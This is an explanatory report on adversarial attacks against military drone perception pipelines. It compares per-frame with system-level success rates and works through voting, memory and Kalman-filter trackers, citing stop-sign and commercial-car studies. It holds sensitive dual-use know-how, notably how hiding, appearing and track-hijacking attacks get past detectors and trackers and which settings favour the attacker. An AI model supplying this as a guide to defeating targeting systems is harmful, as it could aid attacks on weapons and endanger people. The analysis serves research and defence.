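# Attacks on isolated classifiers versus complete military perception pipelines

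## What a military perception system does after the classifier

A military perception system uses sensor data, such as drone video, to identify objects and their locations. A person or a machine then acts on that information. The part that recognises objects is usually a neural network, a model that learns from labelled example images. Researchers have known for more than a decade that an attacker can alter an image to make such a model err, but most published attacks are tested on one model processing one image at a time. A system in the field has several more stages between that model and any action.

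The model may be a classifier or a detector. A classifier assigns one label to an image or to a cropped part of one. A detector searches a whole scene and gives each object it finds a box, a label and a confidence score. The difference matters because a single object seldom fills a camera's image. *Standard detectors aren't (currently) fooled by physical adversarial stop signs* (Lu, Sibai and colleagues, 2017) argues that a road sign classifier has little use except as a component of a sign detector. *Physical Adversarial Examples for Object Detectors* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2018) explains that detectors are also harder to fool, because the object may sit anywhere in the scene and at any size, the model can draw on the surroundings, and an attack has to work on every candidate box that might contain the object.

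An adversarial pattern is a change to an image or a physical surface designed to make a model err. OpenAI's *Attacking machine learning with adversarial examples* (2017) compares such patterns to "optical illusions for machines". A patch is a printed adversarial pattern. A tiny change can be enough to fool a model in a single digital image, but a physical object needs a much larger one. In *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors*, Lu, Sibai and Fabry (2017) made three altered stop signs that all fooled a detector when the researchers inserted them digitally into video. When they printed the signs and filmed them from a passing car, only the one with the most extreme pattern worked well.

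A hiding attack is meant to stop a system from detecting a real object, and an appearing attack is meant to make it report an object that is not there. Eykholt and colleagues tried both on stop signs. They reported extensive results for hiding but only preliminary results for the appearing attack, which used stickers that a detector mistook for signs.

Attacks also differ in what the attacker knows. A white-box attack uses knowledge of the target model's internals, while a black-box attack does without it, often by relying on transfer, in which a pattern made against one model also works on another. Eykholt and colleagues designed a poster to hide a stop sign from the YOLO v2 detector, which missed the sign in 85.6% of video frames in the laboratory and 72.5% outdoors. When they tested the same poster on a second detector, Faster R-CNN, it missed the sign in 85.9% of frames in the laboratory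 but only 40.2% outdoors, so the attack transferred much less well outdoors.

Weapons are captured in war, and an attacker who recovers an intact, unencrypted computer module could in principle read the model from it and so gain white-box knowledge. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) reports that the module in a Russian Molniya drone was unencrypted. *Ukraine's Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare*, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington research institute, found that Ukrainian developers encrypt their onboard software to make it hard to reverse-engineer.

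### From an image to an action

In a hypothetical case, a drone flies at 20 metres per second towards a parked truck 800 metres away, filming at 30 frames per second. The approach lasts 40 seconds and yields 1,200 frames. Someone has fixed a pattern to the truck to hide it.

The camera receives light and outputs a frame, a grid of colour values. If the frame is 1,920 pixels wide and covers 60 degrees, a seven-metre truck seen from the side is about 15 pixels long at 800 metres and about 116 at 100 metres. A pattern one metre wide spans about two pixels at 800 metres, so the frame records hardly any of its detail.

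The detector receives one frame and passes on a list of boxes. YOLO v2, for example, lays a 19-by-19 grid over the frame and proposes five boxes for each cell, 1,805 in all. It then discards the boxes with low confidence (below 25% by default) and removes duplicates. For the truck, the list might contain one entry with the label "truck", a confidence of 62%, and the coordinates of the box. If the pattern pushes every box around the truck below the threshold, the list is empty, and later stages receive no information about boxes that fell just short.

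Next, the software combines the lists from a run of recent frames into a steadier one, perhaps by averaging confidence scores or by keeping only detections that appear in most of the last ten frames. This removes a false box that appears only briefly, and it can fill a short gap in detections.

The tracker links the steadier boxes that belong to the same object into a track, the system's running record of that object's position and motion. In each frame, it predicts where each known object should be, matches new boxes to the predictions, and updates the tracks. It creates a track after a set number of consecutive detections (the confirmation count, H) and drops one after a set number of frames without a match (the deletion count, R). Its output, such as "object 7, truck, stationary" with a location, no longer depends on any single image.

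A thermal imager can then supply separate evidence. It records infrared radiation, so a warm engine stands out, and ink that disrupts the daylight camera's detector may not affect it. Sensor fusion combines data from several sensors, here the camera and the thermal imager, into one estimate. The thermal evidence can be poor even without an attacker, since a truck that has stood all night may be as cold as the ground around it.

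The operator's display draws that account over the live video as a labeled box. The operator decides whether to accept the target, reject it or look again, and passes that decision on. If the detector missed the truck, the screen shows no box, and the operator has to spot it unaided.

In the last stage, the system receives an approved target and either steers the drone or sends coordinates to another weapon. A system that steers the drone works in a closed loop, because its output moves the drone and so changes the next image. An error that turns the drone a few degrees may take the truck out of view, or may bring the camera round to a side of the truck that the pattern does not cover.

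### Three kinds of military system

Few real systems contain every stage in this form. Three broad kinds differ in which stages they have and in where the person sits.

| | Surveillance video with an analyst | Aided target recognition | Drone that guides itself in its last seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Detector | Labels objects in the video | Suggests targets to a gunner or pilot | Optional, if the pilot picks the target |
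| Track | Follows an object over time | Holds the lock while the operator decides | Essential, because it steers the drone |
| Other sensors | Many | Depends on the vehicle or aircraft | Sometimes none |
| Person's part | Checks labels before anyone orders a strike | Decides whether to fire | Chooses the target, then may lose contact |

The United States' Maven Smart System is the best-known example of the first kind. According to CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, computer-vision models find potential targets in live satellite or drone video and mark them with a yellow box on the user's screen. Analysts validate the labels. A single map combines drone video, radar, signals intelligence and other feeds, and the user can compare available weapons and order a strike from the same screen. US Central Command's installation drew on 179 data sources in 2024. The system helped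 American forces strike more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours of the war in Iran, a pace that affects how long anyone can spend on one label. Rozouvan (2026), in *Maven Smart System achieves full operating capability with NATO*, reported that NATO's version reached full operational capability on 22 June 2026.

A model built for this kind of system could also be used in others. The National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency has produced computer-vision models for Maven, and its *GEOINT Artificial Intelligence* lists delivering such models to the armed services for use on autonomous systems as one of the agency's objectives. The same detector could then send its output to an analyst in one system and to a flight controller in another, and a test of the detector alone would give the same score for both.

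In aided target recognition, software points out targets to the person who controls the weapon, such as a gunner in an armoured vehicle or a pilot. Remotely piloted Ukrainian strike drones are a documented example. CSIS found in its report on Ukraine that automatic recognition had extended the range at which drones can recognise targets from 300 metres to an average of one kilometre in combat, and to two kilometres in the best conditions, while operators could still override it. OSINTukraine's *Ukrainian one-way attack drones adopt AI-assisted targeting while keeping humans in control* (2025) describes a pilot's display with green boxes around potential targets. This blog post summarises a newspaper's interpretation of combat footage, so it is better evidence of what the pilot sees than of how the software works.

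Drones of the third kind guide themselves once the pilot has chosen a target. The pilot clicks on it while the video link still works, the Kyiv Independent explained, and the drone keeps heading for it after jamming breaks the link. One current model, the Kolibri 10 Advance, carries a guidance module called TFL-1 and can finish an attack without its operator after lock-on, according to 24 Канал's *Український FPV-дрон з ШІ навчився атакувати навіть після втрати зв'язку* (2026). CSIS's report on Ukraine estimated that autonomous navigation raises the share of successful engagements from around 10–20% to around 70–80%.

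A speaker in CSIS's *The Russia-Ukraine Drone War* described an add-on module that sometimes consists of only a camera and a chip. 24 Канал's *Працює вночі та під РЕБ* (2026) reports that a related drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1-T, has a thermal camera for night work, but this doesn't mean that the drone compares the thermal image with data from a second sensor. In the simplest of these drones, the pilot clicks on the target and the software only has to follow that region of the image. Such a drone may therefore have no detector for an adversarial pattern to defeat.

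It is uncertain how long a person will remain even at the start of the chain. In June 2025, the Institute for the Study of War judged in *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet* that drones with such functions generally still needed an operator to identify the target. In October 2026, Kakissis reported in *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* a warning by President Zelenskyy that AI might lead battlefield decisions as soon as the next year. DroneXL reported that the Molniya drone mentioned above chose its own target on 6 July 2026 and killed three civilians at a petrol station in Zaporizhzhia. Small Wars Journal (2026) discussed a Ukrainian test in which drones reportedly had full authority to select and strike targets, but the claim comes from one drone developer and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

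### Two ways of scoring an attack

The stop-sign percentages above are per-frame success rates, meaning the share of single images in which the attack fools the model. The system-level success rate is the share of trials in which the attack changes what the whole system does. The truck's 1,200 frames make up one trial. The tester has to define beforehand what counts as a change, such as a miss, a late detection or a strike on the wrong object.

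One rate does not determine the other. Suppose the pattern hides the truck in the first 600 frames, for a per-frame rate of 50%. The drone then finds the truck at 400 metres with 20 seconds to spare, so the attack has only delayed detection. Suppose instead that the pattern works only in the last 60 frames, or 5%. A self-guiding drone may lose its target in the final two seconds and miss, but one that keeps flying towards the last known position of a parked truck will probably still hit it. In this second case, even someone who knew exactly which frames were fooled could not predict the outcome without knowing how the later stages handle them.

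Frames a thirtieth of a second apart show almost the same picture, so failures tend to come in runs. If frames were independent, a pattern that worked in 90% of them would work in all 30 frames of a given second only about 4% of the time, and a system that needed one good frame per second would be fairly safe. Because failures cluster, the true figure could be far higher.

*Note on Attacking Object Detectors with Adversarial Stickers* (Eykholt, Evtimov and colleagues, 2017) shows why the timing of detections matters. In its video of a real stop sign with stickers on it, YOLO v2 detected the sign only when the camera was close. The researchers judged that a self-driving car would probably have seen the sign too late to brake. A per-frame score counts those close-up detections against the attacker, even though they would not have helped the car. An analyst studying surveillance footage, however,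 may need only one clear close view to recognise the truck, whatever happened in the other 1,199 frames.

### Do later stages absorb errors or add to them?

The question goes back to 2017, when Lu, Sibai and colleagues argued in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection* that a moving car would read an altered stop sign correctly in most frames and so usually make the right decision. A week later, Athalye (2017) responded in *Robust adversarial inputs* with images that fooled a classifier, though not a detector, across many scales and angles. In October, Lu and colleagues showed that printed signs that had fooled a classifier did not fool two standard detectors. But by December, Eykholt and colleagues had made patterns that did fool detectors, as had three of the original sceptics.

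That settled whether a printed pattern can fool a detector. It left open what happens afterwards, and there are two opposing hypotheses.

One view is that later stages absorb the model's errors, so laboratory scores overstate the risk. Averaging removes brief mistakes, a track survives a short gap, and a second sensor or a person catches some of the rest. Designers also have to plan for failure even without an attacker. *Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (2018) points out that stop signs blow over in the wind and that no detector is perfect, so a self-driving car needs a control system that copes safely with a missed sign. This argument applies only partly to military equipment. Smoke and foliage also cause missed detections, but a drone two seconds from its target cannot slow down when in doubt, as a car can. An attacker can also try to make errors cluster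 at the worst moment, which natural errors do not do.

The second hypothesis is that later stages add their own weaknesses, so the scores understate the risk. *Safety in Embodied AI* (Li, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of more than 500 papers, holds that perception errors "propagate and amplify" through the rest of a system, and it catalogues attacks aimed directly at trackers and at sensor fusion. A stage with memory, such as a tracker, can turn a short error into a lasting one. A test of the detector alone cannot detect this damage because it does not include the tracker.

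Both hypotheses can hold for the same piece of equipment. If the truck-hunting drone accepts a target only when the daylight and thermal cameras agree, an appearing attack has to fool both cameras and a hiding attack only one. If a detection from either camera is enough, an appearing attack has to fool only one and a hiding attack has to fool both. An attack's success also depends heavily on whether it is adaptive, meaning its designer knew about the defence or later stage it has to get past. *Weighted Average Precision* (2020) reports that, in tests on self-driving perception, object tracking made attacks harder but carefully made patterns still got through.

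That result, like most of the evidence, comes from civilian driving, where *Does Physical Adversarial Example Really Matter to Autonomous Driving?* (2023) addresses the system-level question. For battlefield systems, the operational risk remains "largely unknown", according to the *SABER* programme page of DARPA, the US defence research agency.

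## Combining frames: voting, filtering and memory

Software that combines frames can count recent detections, average their confidence scores, or keep a detection in memory after the detector loses the object. Engineers developed these methods to handle ordinary noise. Their effect on an attack depends on whether the attacker wants to hide an object or make one appear.

### Voting

In M-of-N voting, the software accepts an object once the detector has found it in at least M of N consecutive frames. *Constrained Deep Reinforcement Learning for Cognitive Radar Resource Management* (2026) describes the same rule as the standard model for starting a radar track, and uses a version that requires three detections within four scans.

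Let p be the probability that the detector finds the object in any one frame. If the frames are independent, the probability that the vote accepts the object is:

P(accept) = Σ C(N, k) × p^k × (1 − p)^(N − k), summed over k from M to N

C(N, k) is the number of ways to choose k frames out of N. Each term is the probability of exactly k detections, and the sum covers every count high enough to pass.

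If a pattern hides the parked truck in 70% of frames, p is 0.3. With a 3-of-5 vote, the probability of exactly three detections is 10 × 0.3³ × 0.7², or 13.2%. Four detections add 2.8% and five add 0.2%, so the vote finds the truck in about 16% of windows. The detector alone finds it in 30% of frames, so the vote helps the attacker. A majority vote amplifies whichever result is more common. If the pattern worked in only 30% of frames, the vote would find the truck in 84% of windows.

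But a five-frame window lasts only a sixth of a second, and the drone gets many of them. Over ten independent windows, the probability that the vote detects the truck at least once is 1 − 0.837^10, or about 83%. That figure is the relevant one if the system puts a lasting marker on a map, because one detection is enough. If the system steers by the truck's current position, the relevant figure is 16%, because it must detect the truck in the current window and a detection from a second ago may be of little use.

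Designers use voting despite its drawbacks because it removes false alarms. The table gives the probability that each rule accepts an object, assuming the frames are independent.

| Detector reports the object in | 1-of-5 rule | 3-of-5 rule | 5-of-5 rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% of frames | 23% | 0.1% | Almost 0% |
| 30% of frames | 83% | 16% | 0.2% |
| 70% of frames | 99.8% | 84% | 17% |
| 95% of frames | Almost 100% | 99.9% | 77% |

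A shed that the detector mistakes for a truck in 5% of frames would pass a 1-of-5 rule in about one of every four or five windows, and a 3-of-5 rule in about one of every 860. The 30% row could describe either a real truck under a strong hiding attack or a fake truck produced by a weak appearing attack. A vote only counts detections, so any setting that recovers the real truck also lets in the fake one.

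Kononov (2025), in *An Efficient Method for Evaluating the Feasibility of Spaceborne SAR*, works through the same trade-off for finding ships with satellite radar. The votes come from pixels in one image instead of frames in a video, but the formula is the same. A 1-of-10 rule raises a 36.9% chance of detection per pixel to 99% for the ship, but it also multiplies a small false-alarm rate by about ten. Kononov therefore chooses the lowest threshold that keeps the false-alarm rate for the whole ship below the rate for a single pixel.

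An attacker who knows the voting rule can work out how many frames the pattern has to affect. To hide an object from a 3-of-5 vote, the pattern has to cause at least three misses in every five-frame window, because the object will be reported in any window with fewer. Making an object appear takes three detections in just one window.

### Running averages of confidence

A vote counts a detection at 26% confidence the same as one at 95%, whereas a running average uses the confidence scores themselves. One simple version weights the newest frame's score at 20% and the previous average at 80%, and shows the object while the result stays above a threshold.

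If the truck normally scores 62% and the threshold is 25%, the average stays above the threshold for four hidden frames and drops below it on the fifth, so a hiding attack that works in shorter bursts has no visible effect. After a long run of hidden frames, the average is close to zero, and the truck needs three clear frames to reappear. A false box gets through sooner if its confidence is high. At 95%, it passes the threshold on its second frame, whereas a 3-of-5 vote would require three.

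Averaging also lets an attack succeed even when the detector finds the truck in every frame. Suppose a pattern lowers the detector's confidence in the truck from 62% to 30%. If the detection threshold is 25%, a per-frame test would record a detection every time and give the attack a success rate of zero. But if the later stage alerts the operator only when the average exceeds 40%, the operator never gets an alert.

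Adding up scores carries a different risk. *Multi-UAV Tracking Evaluation Using 5G Uplink Signals* (2026), which simulates drone tracking by radio, warns that a fusion stage will be overconfident if it accumulates the confidence of single detections over a track's lifetime and treats the result as confidence in the track. The same mistake with video would help an appearing attack. If software started from even odds and treated ten frames at 60% confidence as independent evidence, it would reach about 98% confidence. That figure would be too high, because ten frames of the same printed pattern are closer to one piece of evidence recorded ten times.

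### Frames that fail together

The binomial formula assumes that frames are independent, but a printed pattern tends to fool the detector in runs of consecutive frames.

Let x be the probability that the attack fools the detector in one frame. The probability of fooling it in all m frames is x^m if the frames are independent, x if they all succeed or fail together, and somewhere in between if they are positively correlated. For a pattern that works in 70% of frames, the range is 17% to 70% over five frames and 0.002% to 70% over thirty. Even a little correlation can raise this probability greatly. If all thirty frames shared one outcome in a tenth of approaches and were independent in the rest, the attack would fool all thirty about 7% of the time, about 3,000 times as often as if the frames were always independent.

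Correlation between frames can help either the attacker or the defender, depending on how long it lasts. In the example above, ten independent windows gave an 83% chance of finding the truck. If the pattern either works or fails throughout the approach, that chance falls to 30%, and extra windows add nothing. If each outcome instead lasts for one window, a fraction of a second, and then changes at random, the chance rises to 97%, because the detections arrive in bursts and a burst passes the vote easily.

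A radar can obtain independent detections by changing its frequency at each look, as *Time Allocation of a Set of Radars in a Multitarget Environment* (2009) points out. A camera filming a printed pattern has no equivalent setting, so its detections become independent only when the range, angle or light changes.

### Four commercial cars

The best public evidence on how a complete product handles repeated views of an object comes from research on road signs. In *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, Wang, Xie and colleagues (2025) tested hiding attacks on four commercial car models with cameras that read signs and show them to the driver. They did not name the models, but estimated that their sample represented at least a third of such systems sold in the United States in 2023.

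The researchers chose three published attacks that had already transferred between models in physical tests: the stop-sign attack by Eykholt and colleagues, and attacks published by Zhao and colleagues in 2019 and Jia and colleagues in 2022. They designed the patterns to fool two research detectors, for stop signs and 25 mph speed limit signs, which gave 30 combinations to test on the cars. They drove past each sign three times at 5 mph on the roof of a parking structure. They counted an attack as successful if the car failed to display the sign.

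The attack succeeded every time in two of the 30 combinations, both with stop signs, and never in the other 28. Its overall success rate was therefore 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% for transfer to other models in the original papers. Those papers' rates ranged from 18.9% for the attack by Eykholt and colleagues to 89.8% for the one by Jia and colleagues.

The 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, and each of those worked in all three runs. An attacker who picked a pattern at random for an unknown car would have had poor odds, but one who had found a working combination could have relied on it. Outcomes can therefore be strongly correlated between runs, although three runs are too few to rule out occasional exceptions. Wang and colleagues explained that 30 runs per test would have taken at least ten hours for each car, during which the light would have changed too much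 for a fair comparison.

Memory partly explains the low rate. Wang and colleagues showed a car a stop sign for one second, then hid it, and 60 seconds later the car still had it in memory. The car stores the sign's type and location until it has driven past the place where the sign stood. The researchers named this "spatial memorization" and found that it is common in commercial systems. A hiding attack therefore has to prevent the car from ever detecting the sign well enough to store it, because covering the sign afterwards makes no difference.

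Earlier experiments with fake signs suggested that a false object could fool a driving system even if it appeared only briefly. *MobilBye* (2019) reports that a projected speed limit sign fooled a Mobileye 630 PRO, a driver-assistance camera, when it appeared for 100 milliseconds, while shorter projections failed. In *Demo* (2021), Nassi, Mirsky and colleagues inserted a stop sign for half a second into an advertisement on a roadside screen, and a Tesla Model X on Autopilot stopped in the road. Both used images that a person would also recognise as signs, so they are evidence of how long a false object has to last, but not of whether an adversarial pattern can produce one.

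### Scoring an attack on a system that remembers

Wang and colleagues based two measures of system-level success on this finding. They divide the approach to the sign into m segments of length v × t, where v is the car's speed and t is the time it needs to store a detected sign. The attack's success rates in these segments are f1, f2, ..., fm.

A hiding attack fails as soon as the car stores the sign, so it has to succeed in the first segment, the second and every other one. If the segments are independent, the probabilities multiply:

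System-level hiding = f1 × f2 × … × fm

An appearing attack needs the car to store the false sign only once. It fails only if it fails in every segment, and the probability of that is the product of the separate failure rates. Subtracting from one gives:

System-level appearing = 1 − (1 − f1) × (1 − f2) × … × (1 − fm)

For the same set of segment rates, the system-level hiding rate can never exceed the system-level appearing rate. The hiding rate is the product of the segment rates, which all lie between zero and one, so it is at most the lowest of them. Likewise, the product of the failure rates is at most the lowest failure rate, so the appearing rate is at least the highest segment rate.

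The gap between hiding and appearing attacks grows quickly with the number of segments. If both succeed 50% of the time in each segment, their success rates over two segments are 25% for hiding and 75% for appearing. Over five segments, they are about 3% and 97%. The average per-frame rate is 50% throughout. In an example from the researchers' slides, an attack fails completely in one segment and succeeds completely in another. Its average is also 50%, but it hides nothing and always makes the false sign appear.

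These formulas assume that segments are independent, so the earlier calculations on correlation apply here too. If outcomes were perfectly correlated, the system-level success rate would equal the lowest segment rate for hiding attacks and the highest for appearing attacks. With five segments at 50% each, both rates would be 50% and the gap would vanish. In the example from the slides, the rates would remain 0% for hiding and 100% for appearing. Appearing attacks therefore keep their advantage even under perfect correlation if a pattern works at some distances and fails at others. If the success rate is the same at every distance, the advantage depends on how quickly outcomes change during the approach.

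### Published attacks with new scores

The researchers printed the three hiding attacks again, filmed them outdoors at distances of up to 30 metres, and calculated both kinds of score. They averaged the results over speeds of 25 to 35 mph and storage times of 0.05 seconds to one second. The first four rows of the table show results for white-box attacks. The last two rows show averages over six other detectors that the patterns were not made for.

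| Attack | Per-frame rate | Calculated system-level rate |
|---|---|---|
| Hiding, Eykholt and colleagues | 56.8% | 6.6% |
| Hiding, Zhao and colleagues | 87.1% | 45.1% |
| Hiding, Jia and colleagues | 47.5% | 5.2% |
| Appearing, Zhao and colleagues | 29.1% | 87.6% |
| Hiding by transfer, Zhao and colleagues | 38.9% | 12.4% |
| Appearing by transfer, Zhao and colleagues | 31.7% | 64.2% |

Zhao and colleagues had published both a hiding attack and an appearing attack. The hiding attack's per-frame score was about three times as high, at 87.1% against 29.1%, but the appearing attack was almost twice as strong at the system level.

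Improvements to an attack can also matter less when success is measured at the system level. One refinement made an appearing attack work better across a range of distances, raising its average per-frame success rate from 67.6% to 82.8%. The system-level rate rose only from 98.2% to 100%, because the simpler version already succeeded at some point during nearly every approach.

The transfer results help explain the tests on real cars. The 6.67% and 51.6% rates differ for two reasons. The cars ran different models from those in the papers, and the dashboard records a system-level result. When Wang and colleagues tested all three hiding attacks on the six other detectors, the average per-frame rate was 39.1%. Rescoring the same data to account for memory lowered it to 12.6%. Most of the drop therefore came from the scoring, which supports the researchers' view that memory was a major reason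 the attacks failed on the cars. They could not inspect the commercial systems to confirm this.

The calculated rates depend heavily on the assumed storage time. At 30 mph, a car covers the last 30 metres in a little over two seconds. If it needs a full second to store a sign, it has about two chances, and a pattern that works 90% of the time at each chance would hide the sign on about 81% of approaches. With a storage time of 0.05 seconds, it has about 45 chances, and the same pattern would hide the sign on less than 1% of approaches. An average over that range therefore doesn't represent any particular car. The real tests were driven at 5 mph, so the last 30 metres took more than 13 seconds. This gave the cars several times as many chances to store the sign as they would have at normal road speeds, and may have made the hiding attacks look weaker than they are.

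Even so, when transferred to other detectors, each of these attacks had at least one range of distances at which it worked in at most 21% to 30% of frames. Under the same model, an attack cannot hide an object from the full system more often than that, however strongly its outcomes at different distances are correlated.

*T2I-Based Physical-World Appearance Attack against Traffic Sign Recognition Systems in Autonomous Driving* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer appearing attack that fits the predicted pattern. It uses images that detectors take for road signs but people mostly do not. At night, the false stop sign fooled a research detector in only 47.8% of frames, which the team judged enough for complete success against a system with memory. They then drove two commercial cars past false speed limit and "children crossing" signs, ten times for each arrangement, and the cars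 displayed the false sign in 97% of runs. Comparing this with the 6.67% for hiding would exaggerate the effect of memory, because the attack was newer and the cars and signs were different. Showing a false sign on the dashboard is also a weaker result than making the car brake. In the team's simulations, older appearing attacks that worked only at short range never made the car stop.

Memory has a similar effect on defences. As Wang and colleagues note, a defence against hiding attacks has to work in only one segment, because the car then remembers the sign. A defence against appearing attacks has to work in every segment, so given enough independent segments, a filter that catches an adversarial pattern half the time could be useful against hiding attacks but nearly useless against appearing attacks.

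### Parked trucks, moving trucks and short looks

The closest military equivalent of a road sign is a stationary object, such as a parked truck, a radar site or an ammunition store, watched by a drone for a long time. Printed patterns are a poor way to hide such an object from a system that keeps its detections, because the pattern only has to fail for one stretch of video. At 30 frames per second, an hour of video contains 21,600 non-overlapping five-frame windows. If a pattern hid the truck in 95% of frames and frames were independent, a 3-of-5 vote would still detect it about 25 times. Correlation between frames would group these detections into fewer, longer stretches, probably when the drone reached an angle that the pattern was not made for.

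The same arithmetic helps false targets. A pattern on a sheet or a cheap decoy might look like a launcher from only one direction, but a drone circling the site will eventually see it from that direction. If the system then stores the object on a shared map, the false launcher stays there after the camera has moved on. Where analysts check labels, the immediate harm is the time they lose. The results on road signs suggest that a per-frame score of 30% for appearing attacks is already serious, although a force worried mainly about concealment could tolerate a low score.

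Military designers are likely to be more careful than car makers about what they store. A road scene contains few places where a sign could be, while a drone's wide view may contain a thousand rocks, sheds and wrecks that resemble a vehicle. If the detector mistook each of them for a truck in 5% of frames, a 3-of-5 vote with permanent memory would put about 12 false trucks on the map within ten windows, or less than two seconds. A 1-of-5 vote would put more than 900 there. The designer can require more detections before storing an object or delete old ones sooner, but either change makes hiding easier again.

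The analogy is weaker still for moving targets. The cars tie their memory to a fixed location, which works because signs do not move. A truck travelling at 15 metres per second covers 900 metres in a minute, so its remembered position is soon out of date. To keep the benefit of memory, the system needs a tracker to update the position as the truck moves, and the tracker depends on new detections.

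Many military looks are also short. A drone that clears a treeline for a third of a second records ten frames, or two voting windows. Against the pattern that hides the truck in 70% of frames, the drone has a 30% chance of finding the truck at least once, the same as from a single frame without voting. If there is only one window, an attack with a given success rate in that window is equally good at hiding an object or creating one. Memory helps against hiding attacks only over repeated looks, which a weapon in its last second of flight no longer has time for.

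Some attackers want to change an object's label, for instance from a military truck to a bus, rather than hide an object or invent one. Wang and colleagues did not test this on the cars, but they concluded that the result would depend on whether a later label replaces the one in memory. If the system keeps the first label, the attack has to work at long range, where the system first recognises the object; otherwise it has to work at the end of the approach. Keeping the first label means relying on the view with the fewest pixels, while keeping the newest means relying on a view that the attacker may have had more chance to prepare for.

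## Object tracking as a filter and as a target

In tracking by detection, the most common approach, the tracker decides in each new frame which of the detector's boxes belongs to a moving truck. This method tolerates many of the detector's errors, but it relies on assumptions about how objects move, and several published attacks exploit those assumptions.

### From boxes to tracks

Suppose the truck is now driving across the camera's view at 7 metres per second, about 190 metres from the drone. Its bounding box is 60 pixels wide and moves 2 pixels to the right in each frame.

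Trackers usually estimate this motion with a Kalman filter, a method that combines a prediction with a noisy measurement. For each track, the filter stores a position and a velocity. When a new frame arrives, it first predicts where the object should be:

Predicted position = position + velocity × time between frames

Predicted velocity = velocity

It then compares the prediction with the detected box and updates both values:

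Gap = detected position − predicted position

New position = predicted position + K₁ × gap

New velocity = predicted velocity + K₂ × gap

The gains, K₁ and K₂, set how strongly the filter reacts to the gap. Let P be the variance of the error in the predicted position, C the covariance between the errors in predicted position and velocity, and N the variance of the detector's position error. Then K₁ = P / (P + N) and K₂ = C / (P + N). A designer who expects a noisy detector sets a high N, which makes both gains small and keeps the track close to the prediction. P grows in every frame without a matching box, so the filter reacts more strongly to the first box that matches again.

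With gains of 0.6 and 0.3 per frame, a prediction at pixel 500 and a detection at pixel 503 give a new position of 501.8 and a new velocity of 2.9 pixels per frame. If the next errors are in the opposite direction, they cancel most of this one.

Before the tracker can update a track, it has to choose a box for that track. It usually compares boxes by their overlap, which is the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. If two boxes of the same size have width w and are offset sideways by d, their overlap is (w − d) / (w + d), so a 20-pixel offset gives the truck's 60-pixel-wide box an overlap of 50%. With several objects in view, the tracker picks the set of track-box pairs with the highest total overlap and rejects any pair below a minimum, such as 30%.

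An unmatched box counts towards the H detections needed for a new track. An unmatched track continues at its last known velocity until it reaches the deletion count, R.

### Erasing a track

*Fooling Detection Alone Is Not Enough* (Jia, Lu and colleagues, 2020) was the first paper to study attacks on a self-driving car's detector and tracker together. (This is a different group from the Jia and colleagues behind the road sign attack described above.) The paper used a recommended setting in which H covers 0.2 seconds of video and R covers two seconds, which at 30 frames per second gives H = 6 and R = 60.

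To erase an object that already has a track, a hiding attack has to fool the detector in about 60 frames in a row, because a single matching detection restarts the tracker's count of missed frames. An attack that fools the detector in 59 of 60 frames scores 98.3% on a per-frame test but does not remove the track.

If frames are independent, an attack with a 98% success rate per frame has about a 30% chance (0.98^60) of fooling all 60 frames. A 50% chance requires a per-frame rate of 98.9%, and a 90% chance requires 99.8%. The best road test that Jia and colleagues knew of had reached 72%. If frames are correlated, the chance of fooling all 60 at a 98% per-frame rate could be well above 30%.

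The 98% figure applies only to objects that already have a track, though later papers often repeat it as the standard for any attack on a detector. If the pattern works from the moment the truck comes into view, the attacker only has to prevent any run of six consecutive detections. The table compares the two tasks, assuming that frames are independent and that the drone's approach lasts 40 seconds, or 1,200 frames.

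| Per-frame success of the hiding attack | Erases an existing track in a given two seconds | Erases an existing track at some point in 40 seconds | Prevents any track from forming in 40 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% |
| 70% | Almost 0% | Almost 0% | 54% |
| 90% | 0.2% | 19% | 99.9% |
| 98% | 30% | Almost 100% | Almost 100% |

A pattern that works in 90% of frames would almost always stop the tracker from creating a track, but it would erase an existing one in only about one approach in five. An attacker who prepares the truck before the drone arrives is therefore much more likely to succeed than one who reacts once the drone is following it.

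These figures depend heavily on the settings. Jia and colleagues also tested H = 2 and R = 5, because real systems often use smaller values. With H = 2, the tracker would almost certainly create a track eventually despite the 90% pattern. With R = 5, the pattern would then have a 59% chance of erasing it within the next five frames, so the track would repeatedly appear and disappear.

### Pulling a track off its object

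Jia and colleagues also found that an attacker can break a track without hiding the object for long. Their attack makes the detector report the object's box slightly to one side. If the shifted box still overlaps the prediction enough, the tracker accepts it, and the filter turns the shift into a false velocity.

In the truck example, suppose the filter predicts pixel 500 and the detector reports a box 20 pixels to the left. The overlap is 50%, so the tracker accepts the match. The new position is 488, and the velocity changes from 2 pixels per frame rightward to 4 leftward. If the attack places the next box 20 pixels to the left of the new prediction, the leftward velocity rises to 10 pixels per frame. In the third frame, the filter predicts pixel 462, but the truck is at pixel 504. The detector now works correctly, but the overlap is only 18%, so the tracker rejects the match. The false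 track can drift left for another two seconds, while the real truck has no track until the detector has found it six more times.

Hiding the truck for those two frames would have achieved nothing, because without a detection the filter would have continued at 2 pixels per frame and correctly predicted the truck's position. Smoothing works well for random errors, which mostly cancel out, but errors in the same direction add up in the velocity estimate, and the filter keeps using that wrong velocity after the attack ends.

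To test this, Jia and colleagues drew 100 random clips from the Berkeley Deep Drive driving videos and chose 20 that suited the attack. In ten they tried to move a parked car's track into the road, and in the other ten they tried to move the track of a car ahead out of the road. They counted an attack as successful if the object's box no longer matched any existing track once the attack stopped.

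The attack needed two to three consecutive frames on average, and with three frames it succeeded nearly 100% of the time. A single frame was enough in 30% or 50% of cases, depending on the filter's noise setting. A hiding attack that ignored tracking succeeded at most 25% of the time unless it lasted the full 60 frames. Its occasional successes came when the car changed direction while the object was hidden, so the prediction no longer matched.

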